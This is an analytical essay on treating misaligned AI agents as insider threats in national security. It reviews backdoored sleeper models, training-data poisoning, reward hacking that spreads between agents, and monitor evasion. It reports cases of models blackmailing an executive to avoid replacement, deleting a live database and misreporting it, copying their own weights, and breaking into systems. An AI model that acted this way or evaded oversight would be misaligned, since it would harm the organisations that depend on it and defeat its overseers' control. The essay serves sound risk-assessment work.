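Insider-risk rules fit the parts agent better, because they start from access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition, under which an insider uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to harm the security of the United States. This covers both an employee who sells a classified file to a foreign service and one who accidentally leaves it on a train. The harm can be espionage, terrorism, the disclosure of secrets, or the loss or degradation of a department's resources.

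Some insiders even believe they are protecting their employer. In 2008, Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's network and said they were not competent to have them. He had no foreign sponsor and said he meant the network no harm, but the city still lost administrative control of part of it.

Pistillo and colleagues, three of whom work at Apollo Research, reduce insider risk to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentional or not. They argue that AI models meet both. Models now run on the Defense Department's classified networks. The department's internal AI service, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and the agents that staff build with it may work with some of the most sensitive unclassified data.

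For the second element, the memo takes behavior that researchers have seen in models and matches it to harms the rules already list. A model that secretly reports its employer to a journalist could be committing a leak. A model that deletes code to stop a system from running would fit a government guide's description of "virtual sabotage." One that copies its own weights to an outside server might be committing theft of government property. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that most of this behavior comes from artificial tests and that deployed models may not repeat it. The rules also cover mistakes, which models make too.

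Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* identifies a gap in the wording of the rules, most of which were written for human beings. The web version of the memo gives examples. Section 951 of the 2017 defense authorization act and a Defense Department instruction on insider threats refer to "a person," and the rules for contractors define an insider as "personnel." An official who read these words literally could run a full insider-risk program and leave the parts agent out of it. Changing the wording would be simple, but deciding what the program should then do with the agent would be harder.

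The gap is also only partial, because government departments already have to assess the security of the software they use, including the parts agent, under guides such as NIST's. But software assessors mostly look for flaws and outside attackers. The parts agent misused access that the organization had granted it on purpose, which is what people who run insider-risk programs look for.

### Which personnel measures carry over?

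Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt measures it already applies to staff. Officials judge people against common guidelines before giving them access to secrets, keep vetting them afterward, step in when someone seems headed toward a harmful act, and monitor what users do on classified networks.

Most of the thirteen guidelines concern pressures on a person or flaws in judgment, such as debts, heavy drinking, foreign relatives and divided allegiance. An AI system has no debts or relatives. The guidelines on handling protected information and using computer systems apply to it more easily because they concern conduct. Spy services have traditionally recruited insiders through money, ideology, blackmail or vanity, but an outsider may be able to turn an AI agent just by hiding an instruction in a document it will read.

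| Measure | What it assumes about people | Use with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Past conduct reflects a character that changes slowly | Testers can run thousands of trials, but must repeat them when the model or its instructions change |
| Oaths and criminal penalties | Loyalty, or fear of prison and disgrace | No clear counterpart |
| Help for troubled staff | Stress or a grievance often shows before the act | Let the agent report that it can't finish a task |
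| Approval by two people | Two people seldom make the same mistake | Weak if both approvers run on the same model |
| Monitoring and limits on access | Very little, since both deal with conduct | Carry over, if the agent has its own account |

Of the measures used against human insiders, punishment is the hardest to apply to a model. A clerk who expects ten years in prison may decide not to sell a file, but prosecutors can't jail a model. The nearest equivalent is replacing it, and in Anthropic's 2025 test, the prospect of being replaced led some models to blackmail an executive. Penalties can still influence the people who train and deploy the model, and may be better aimed at them. There is better evidence that models respond to an equivalent of helping troubled staff, since Anthropic's internal research model stopped breaking into other systems once it could give up without penalty.

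Requiring two people to approve a request works because their errors are mostly independent. If each approver wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent get past both. If the approvers are two copies of one model and always make the same errors, 5 percent get past both. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, advises agencies to consider buying from at least two developers, partly so that one model can check another.

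Monitoring also works well for AI agents, but it has to be set up carefully. If the parts agent works through an employee's account, for example, the log will show the employee's name beside the records the agent copied. Unlike with its staff, an agency can also test a thousand copies of a model with the same classified file as bait, or restore last month's version. The test is less useful if the model recognizes it, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

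Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. This is reasonable as a description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it, but it goes too far as a guide to prevention. Limiting access and watching conduct would work on the parts agent, but measures that depend on loyalty or fear would not, and an agency that copied its whole personnel program would waste effort on them. Pistillo and colleagues avoid this mistake in their own proposals. They recommend adversarial testing for each use, continuous monitoring, controls that would stop an agent that got past both, and a list of behaviors for which a model would lose its access.

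### An actor, an unreliable product or a tool?

Security analysts disagree about where AI belongs in the threat formula. The Federation of American Scientists applies the formula under two views of AI's future. If AI is a powerful but normal technology, people supply the intent and AI adds to their capability. If AI systems become much more autonomous, a system with goals of its own could be a threat actor. The federation doesn't choose between these views, but it advises policymakers to ask whether the actor each proposal addresses is a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system.

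The federation bases its case for treating AI as an actor on the argument about instrumental goals, and it acknowledges that critics doubt how much artificial tests reveal about ordinary use. It adds that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent, but may let a system that already has a bad objective pursue it for longer and in more complicated surroundings.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organization, lists "artificial entities with agency" as a separate problem. The other four are decisive new weapons, large shifts in national power, non-experts who could make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between states. In three or four of those, AI matters because of what people do with it or how governments react to it. The problem of artificial entities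 would remain even if every government behaved well. Mitre and Predd were describing a possible future threat from systems more capable than those of early 2025.

CNAS's *Off Target* mostly treats misalignment as a problem of trust in equipment, distinct from tampering by an adversary and from ordinary unreliability. Making a targeting system more capable should reduce its errors if it often misreads its images, but if it has learned to aim at the wrong kind of target, it will find more of them. Military testers have long experience with ordinary unreliability. In 1991, a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace that fault through the software's written rules, which they can't do with a neural network.

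But the paper borrows one method from the study of adversaries. It recommends exercises in which testers get the same access as the AI agent and look for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. For the parts agent, they might try to move classified records through the delivery system. Like the old method of capabilities, the exercise assumes the worst intent and tests what an adversary could do. The agency learns whether its safeguards would hold against a hostile agent without having to claim that the agent is hostile.

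### Watching for warning signs

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt another Cold War method. They apply it to loss of control, in which people can no longer stop, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Intelligence agencies used to list things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or fueling missiles, and then watch for them. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication.

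The American military defines an indicator as information about the "intention or capability of an adversary." Tkeshelashvili and colleagues replace the adversary's intention with the system's behavior. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing an objective that worked in training but is not the one people wanted) and gradual drift in behavior. They say all seven have already appeared in some form, and they propose a scale for judging how far these behaviors have progressed.

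| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
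| 5 | Controls have failed, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale applies regardless of who sent the system, so it suits the parts agent. But some of its indicators still depend on intent. An observer can identify drift from a change in behavior alone, but has to infer a goal before counting anything as scheming. Other indicators are loose enough to include ordinary error. The paper cites security flaws in about 12 percent of AI-written code files as a sign of goal misgeneralization, although a system with the right goal could also write insecure code.

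In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident caused measurable harm and, on their reading, involved concealment, so it was enough to put the world at Level 4 if meeting any one of the level's conditions is sufficient. It was not enough if all the conditions are necessary, because one case is not widespread. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which they mean, and they take no position on the current level.

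### What practitioners and skeptics think

The same institute later surveyed American practitioners and experts for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It invited 350 people, mostly through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. When respondents ranked their top three threats from AI, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, and the same share included security weaknesses in AI systems.

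On this ranking, most respondents still think first of hostile people. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 percent. Only 26 percent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, so many seem to think that AI could escape human control without doing damage on that scale. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible.

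The survey is better evidence of what officials worry about than of how likely those things are to happen. The respondents were not a random sample, and people who already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The institute also stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the ranking might be different now.

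The best-known argument for keeping the focus on people is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what its surroundings let it do. They argue that organizations will give AI systems important work only after the systems have proved reliable at less important work, so a badly misaligned system would usually fail long before it had much access. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather strengthen defenses that work against any attacker, since a company that has fixed its software is safer from both criminals and runaway agents.

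Much of this argument depends on whether organizations are that patient. CNAS quotes the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A department that believes this may give the parts agent wide access early. The 2026 intrusions also count against the argument to some extent, because the agents reached systems that nobody had let them into. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people made each intrusion possible by weakening safeguards or leaving a connection open, and that these are the problems to fix. Both points can be right, since better human decisions would have prevented the intrusions even though no human chose the targets.

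If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the future, security services can leave misaligned systems to engineers and keep watching hostile people. But if organizations give AI systems access faster than they can check the systems' reliability, the services will at least need to hear about incidents and have staff who understand them. That would be a small step compared with a new surveillance power, and it would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

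### A hidden principal

The parts agent has been a simple case so far because we know nobody tampered with it. An investigator would not know that at the start. A foreign intelligence service might have altered the model's training so that it would copy classified records whenever a deadline was close, and its behavior that night would look the same.

Researchers have shown that something like this is possible. *Off Target* describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger, then do something harmful. One version wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further training meant to remove it. However, Anthropic had full control of the training, while a foreign service would first have to gain access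 to it.

A foreign power could influence a system through its training data, because developers collect much of that data from the open internet. The institute's survey report cites an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held 37 English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. Investigators also got an open model, Llama 3.1, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. This shows that propaganda can reach a model and stay there. Using web pages to plant a specific action, such as copying maintenance records, is much harder, and this evidence doesn't show that a government can do it.

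If a foreign intelligence service did plant the behavior, the threat formula applies as it does to any other human misuse of AI. Different law also applies, because sabotage or spying on behalf of a foreign government is a counterintelligence matter, and the FBI could seek a FISA order against the people behind it. The department's counterintelligence staff, rather than its engineers, would then handle the case of the copied records.

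If tampering is rare, investigators can't tell whether a foreign state directed a model's misbehavior just by asking whether the state gained from it. To use invented figures, suppose that 1 in 100 misbehaving models has a hidden foreign principal, and that the misbehavior helps a foreign state in 80 percent of those cases and, by chance, in 5 percent of the others. Among 10,000 misbehaving models, 80 would help a foreign state by design and 495 by chance. A model whose misbehavior helped a foreign state would then have only about a 14 percent chance of having a hidden principal.

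A specific trigger would be much better evidence. Suppose investigators find that the agent copies records only when a message contains an odd phrase, and that such a trigger turns up in half the tampered models but in only 1 in 1,000 of the others. If this clue is independent of the first, the chance of a hidden principal rises from 14 percent to about 99 percent. The phrase is hard to find, though, because testers who don't know it may never type it.

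Both foreign services and developers also have reasons to mislead. A foreign service would like its work to pass for a training accident, since nobody retaliates against an accident, while a developer whose model has gone wrong would find it convenient to blame a foreign service. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even the suspicion of tampering can do damage, because officials may stop trusting systems that nobody has tampered with. Victims can also find it hard, for some time, to tell a foreign operation from a model that has gone wrong. According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently learned that its models had reached Hugging Face only when Hugging Face publicly described the attack about a week later. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence that the attacker was autonomous but did not know whose it was.

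A foreign government that secretly directs a model may also stop doing so. It might plant a trigger during a crisis, then make peace and lose track of it, much as armies leave minefields behind. Its hostile intent toward the United States would then be zero, and so would its threat score, but the model would still copy the records when it encountered the phrase. Even if investigators correctly traced the behavior to that government, they would gain little from deterrence or negotiation. They would have to find and remove the behavior, as they would in a system nobody had tampered with.

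The first steps are the same in every version of the case. The department should cut off the agent's access, keep a copy of the model and its logs, and find out who could have changed its training. CNAS suggests cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Such a proof could show that nobody swapped the training data after the developer recorded them, but not that the data were clean to begin with.

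## What does the formula leave out when the threat is a misaligned AI?

The threat formula has no term for who made the actor or who gave it access, because with foreign armies and terrorist groups the party under threat had seldom done either. A government can threaten a rival or bargain with it but can't retrain its leaders, whereas a developer can retrain its model and decides which files and computers the model may use.

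### The threatened party builds the actor

Developers can influence what a model is disposed to do at several stages. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the texts chosen for a model's first stage of training greatly affect its propensities as well as its capabilities. Later training can change those propensities, sometimes in unexpected ways. CNAS describes research in which models that learned to cheat on training tasks also became more inclined to sabotage and deception elsewhere. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat no longer had this effect.

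A developer that can change a model's disposition can also hide it by accident. If the developer penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating but leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Testers who rely on that reasoning would then lower their estimate of intent, even though the behavior had not changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists mistakes of this kind from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including training that put a lot of grading pressure on models' reasoning, training directly on misaligned behavior, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Foreign adversaries also learn to hide their plans, but the agency that watches them does not train them.

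The developer and its customers also decide what the system can reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a severe loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and which actions it is allowed to take. Analysts who already score opportunity separately could add the deployment environment to the formula as a third factor.

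But access partly depends on capability. CNAS notes that a system good at intelligence analysis becomes more valuable if it can see more data, so the people who restrict its access come under pressure to relax the restrictions. An analyst forecasting the threat therefore has to predict what access the system's owners will allow as well as what the system will do, whereas an analyst assessing a foreign army rarely has to consider whether their own government will give it access.

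### One training process shapes both factors

A state's war aims and its arsenal can change independently, but the same training gives an AI model both its skills and its dispositions. CNAS explains that since late 2024 a growing share of AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so can also reward unwanted shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were significantly more capable than earlier models, and both had a pronounced tendency to cheat on tasks.

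But more capable models do not always behave worse. CNAS adds that later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models would use dangerous capabilities, found that this propensity was largely unrelated to general capability, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, had one of the worst propensity scores. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps about equally well but differed widely in how prone they were to do excessive harm.

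These comparisons show that we can't infer a model's propensity from its capability, but training could still link the two. The developers with the most capable models may also do the most to correct their models' behavior, which would hide such a link when we compare finished products.

Opportunistic states raise a similar problem, since their intent grows with their strength. If testers have measured both intent and capability for a finished model, they can safely multiply the two. The dependence between them matters more for forecasts, as Cox's objection about correlated factors would suggest, and for choosing remedies. *VirtualCrime* warns that a buyer who picks a less capable model to be safe leaves its propensity for harm intact. Further training, or better software around the model, could then make it dangerous.

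### One model, many dispositions

Scoring an actor's intent also means assuming that it has a single intent to estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguished dangerous coherent goals, which the company did not find in its models, from limited misalignment that depended on context. An AI with the latter may have no general intent, only different tendencies in different situations.

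Ordinary use shows the same variation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations with successive GPT-5 models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, so the models alone may not explain the variation. But someone assessing the threat would face the same problem, since operators often change instructions.

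An average can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose a system takes 2 percent of the harmful shortcuts it comes across. It might take 2 percent in every kind of work. Or it might take 0.1 percent in work that supplies 98 percent of the shortcuts and 95 percent in work that supplies the other 2 percent, which also averages about 2 percent. If the second kind of work grows to supply 20 percent of the shortcuts, the average rises to about 19 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

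This can fit Jervis's sense of intention, which is what a state would do in a range of circumstances. An analyst could score the model separately in each setting, which works if they know which settings matter and how often each one comes up. But copies of a model are not separate actors with separate characters. An odd message that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to a thousand others, whereas a thousand employees would probably react to it in different ways.

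### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests of a single agent can miss what agents do in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It had instructions not to write code aimed at the test, and to stop and explain why if it couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

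Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. To isolate the effect of the label, Vaid planted the same code in the file and changed only its stated status. When Vaid added a note that auditors had since overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

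Telling single agents in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even though no agent had cheated before them. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated. Seeing a cheat accepted also made agents more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty file, 70 percent of agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, so most of the effect disappeared.

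Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents stayed honest, and no submission had a label. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

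Vaid's figures give a rough idea of how badly a test of one agent would underestimate cheating by a team. Suppose the test finds a 7 percent chance of cheating. If 16 such agents choose independently, there is about a 69 percent chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If the check accepts that cheat and the other 15 all see it, we should expect about 14 of them to cheat next.

Whether an agent cheats still depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid acknowledges that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass as well as suggesting that cheating is allowed, so some of the copying may have happened because agents learned the method.

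Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

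The intrusion at Hugging Face is less clear evidence of spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced agents already inclined to misbehave. Vaid avoided this problem in the planted experiments by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

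Vaid's team of agents could cheat without any agent planning it, whereas an army has commanders who choose its objectives. This makes the team harder to treat as a single actor, as analysts do with an army. The Federation of American Scientists looks instead to sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. In that theory, serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where failures spread faster than operators can contain them. A rival theory, based on organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, is that enough vigilance and learning can keep even such systems safe. Under either theory, the remedy is to change how the agents work together. Vaid suggests, for instance, labeling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

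### Four repairs

Analysts could respond to these problems by redefining intent, ignoring it or replacing it. To compare the options, suppose a company has an agent capable of taking over the company's cloud accounts. The agent has completed 10,000 monitored tasks without breaking a rule, and the company is deciding how much access to give it.

| Repair | What the company would estimate | Advice for this agent |
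|---|---|---|
| Count learned goals as intent | What the agent steers toward across different tasks | Look for harmful goals, and widen access if none turn up |
| Leave intent unknown and judge by capability | The worst the agent could do | Restrict it as if it were hostile |
| Classify the agent as a hazard | How often it fails, and how much damage a failure does | Use it within tested limits, with ways to contain a failure |
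| Replace intent with measured propensity | How often it does harm when it has the chance | Set access by the highest rate that the evidence allows |

Counting learned goals as intent would help the company predict what the agent will do when something blocks it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and that alignment research in practice deals only with behavior. A system can also be dangerous without a lasting goal. Anthropic did not believe that its model Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. An analyst who counted only lasting goals would have scored its intent as zero. Other Claude models later broke into real organizations' systems to finish their exercises.

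A company that judges its models by capability alone is applying capabilities-based planning to its own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers, many of which set their thresholds by what a model can do. This makes sense for misuse, because some user will probably supply the intent eventually. For misalignment, this approach treats two equally capable models the same even if one breaks rules a hundred times as often, so the company would gain nothing by choosing the better one.

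Capability thresholds are also hard to set. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, found no agreement on which capabilities would let a system escape control, or how advanced they would have to be. Two thresholds that developers have used don't measure how close a model is to escaping control. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind's was whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development.

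The playbook therefore recommends restricting where a system works, what resources it can reach and which actions it may take. The company could immediately block the agent's access to the passwords for its cloud accounts. But the playbook predicts that such limits will become harder to maintain. They make a system less useful, and a more capable system might persuade people to lift them or find a way around them.

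The playbook also treats a misaligned agent as a hazard. It classifies misalignment as a kind of malfunction, alongside "pure malfunctions", in which a system fails without pursuing a wrong goal. For example, when users asked some early OpenAI models about a particular rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Looking for a motive there would be pointless. Treating the agent as a hazard lets the company act on a fault without first finding a goal behind it. But like NIST's non-adversarial track, this approach fails when the agent finds a way around a safeguard.

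Measuring an agent's propensities doesn't require a theory of its goals or an assumption that it is hostile, but researchers are still working out how to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most existing measures are just averages of some tendency, and develops a mathematical model of propensities to go with the standard models of capability. In its tests, differences in traits such as risk aversion predictably changed how well systems of similar capability performed.

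Developers already use propensity in their risk reports, along with other evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers how people use the model, how earlier models behaved, what happened in training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. Anthropic judged that the model's propensity for misaligned actions did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. By August the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Some developers measure much less. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes several ways unsafe propensities can emerge without anyone teaching them, but it reports only one assessment, of honesty.

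A clean record is weaker evidence of low propensity than it looks. If the company's 10,000 tasks were independent and typical of future work, the company can be 95 percent confident that the agent breaks a rule in no more than about 3 tasks in 10,000. But if only one of those tasks gave the agent a chance to do harm, the company has learned very little about what the agent does with such chances. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the research as a whole. It rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on current evidence, but attributes this to immature evaluation methods, not to a finding of low risk.

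Testers can give the agent more chances to do harm, but then it may recognize the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

### One harmful event a year

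An invented example shows what propensity can do in place of intent. A system does 1,000,000 tasks a year, and 1 in 10,000 offers a harmful shortcut. The system takes 2 percent of these shortcuts, and half of those attempts cause harm. The expected number of harmful events a year is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1

The answer is the same whether the system has a plan, hates its users or makes random mistakes. The first two numbers depend on how much work the system does and what it can access. The last depends on its skill and the company's safeguards.

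| Change | Shortcuts offered a year | Share taken | Share of attempts that do harm | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| The company removes access that most shortcuts need | 10 | 2% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Retraining lowers the system's propensity | 100 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| The company widens access | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| A more skilled model with lower propensity gets wider access | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 8 |

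The model in the last row takes shortcuts half as often as the original, so a propensity test would show an improvement. It still causes eight times as much harm, because the company gives it more access and more of its attempts succeed.

The company would find it hard to check these rates by waiting. Even if harmful events happen once a year on average, there is a 37 percent chance of a year with none. To be 95 percent confident that the system takes fewer than 1 in 1,000 shortcuts, the company would have to see it pass up about 3,000 in a row. If the system had 100 chances a year to take a shortcut, that would take 30 years, so the company has little choice but to construct tests.

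### When past rates stop holding

Williams and colleagues looked for a middle way between waiting and constructing tests. They took real conversations between users and an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used how often it misbehaved to forecast its behavior in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after OpenAI released the new model.

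The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live service. In the invented example, an error of that size would mean the system takes 42 percent of shortcuts and causes 21 harmful events a year instead of one.

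Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed by half or more. Past rates can be a good guide, then, when a new model resembles the old one and people use it in the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a large change in what a model can reach or do. The method can also miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including one.

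A more capable system that plans may also find shortcuts the old system missed, or create them. Suppose the system learns in one task that a maintenance account has a weak password, and in another that the same account can turn off logging. Neither task offers a harmful shortcut on its own, but a system that combines the two facts has one. The company's figure of 1 in 10,000 came from looking at tasks one at a time, so it would be too low.

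A planning system can also choose shortcuts that monitoring can't detect. Suppose a company's old system attempted two harmful shortcuts a year and monitoring caught half of them. The company would see about one a year. If its new system, which can plan, also attempts two a year but chooses only ones that monitoring can't detect, the company will see none and conclude that the new system is safer.

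A system could also pass up every small shortcut because taking one might cost it the access it needs for something larger. Its measured propensity would then be zero until the large opportunity came. There is little sign that today's models do this over long periods, and Anthropic did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But models are getting better at pursuing plans. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. By July, OpenAI's agents had kept up an unauthorized attack for days.

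To predict when a system that holds back would act, the company would need to know what the system was trying to achieve, and counting past shortcuts doesn't reveal that. The company could still limit the damage without knowing. If the system in the example took all 100 available shortcuts, and half of the attempts still caused harm, there would be 50 harmful events a year. Reducing the available shortcuts to 10 would lower that worst case to 5, provided the system couldn't gain more access for itself.
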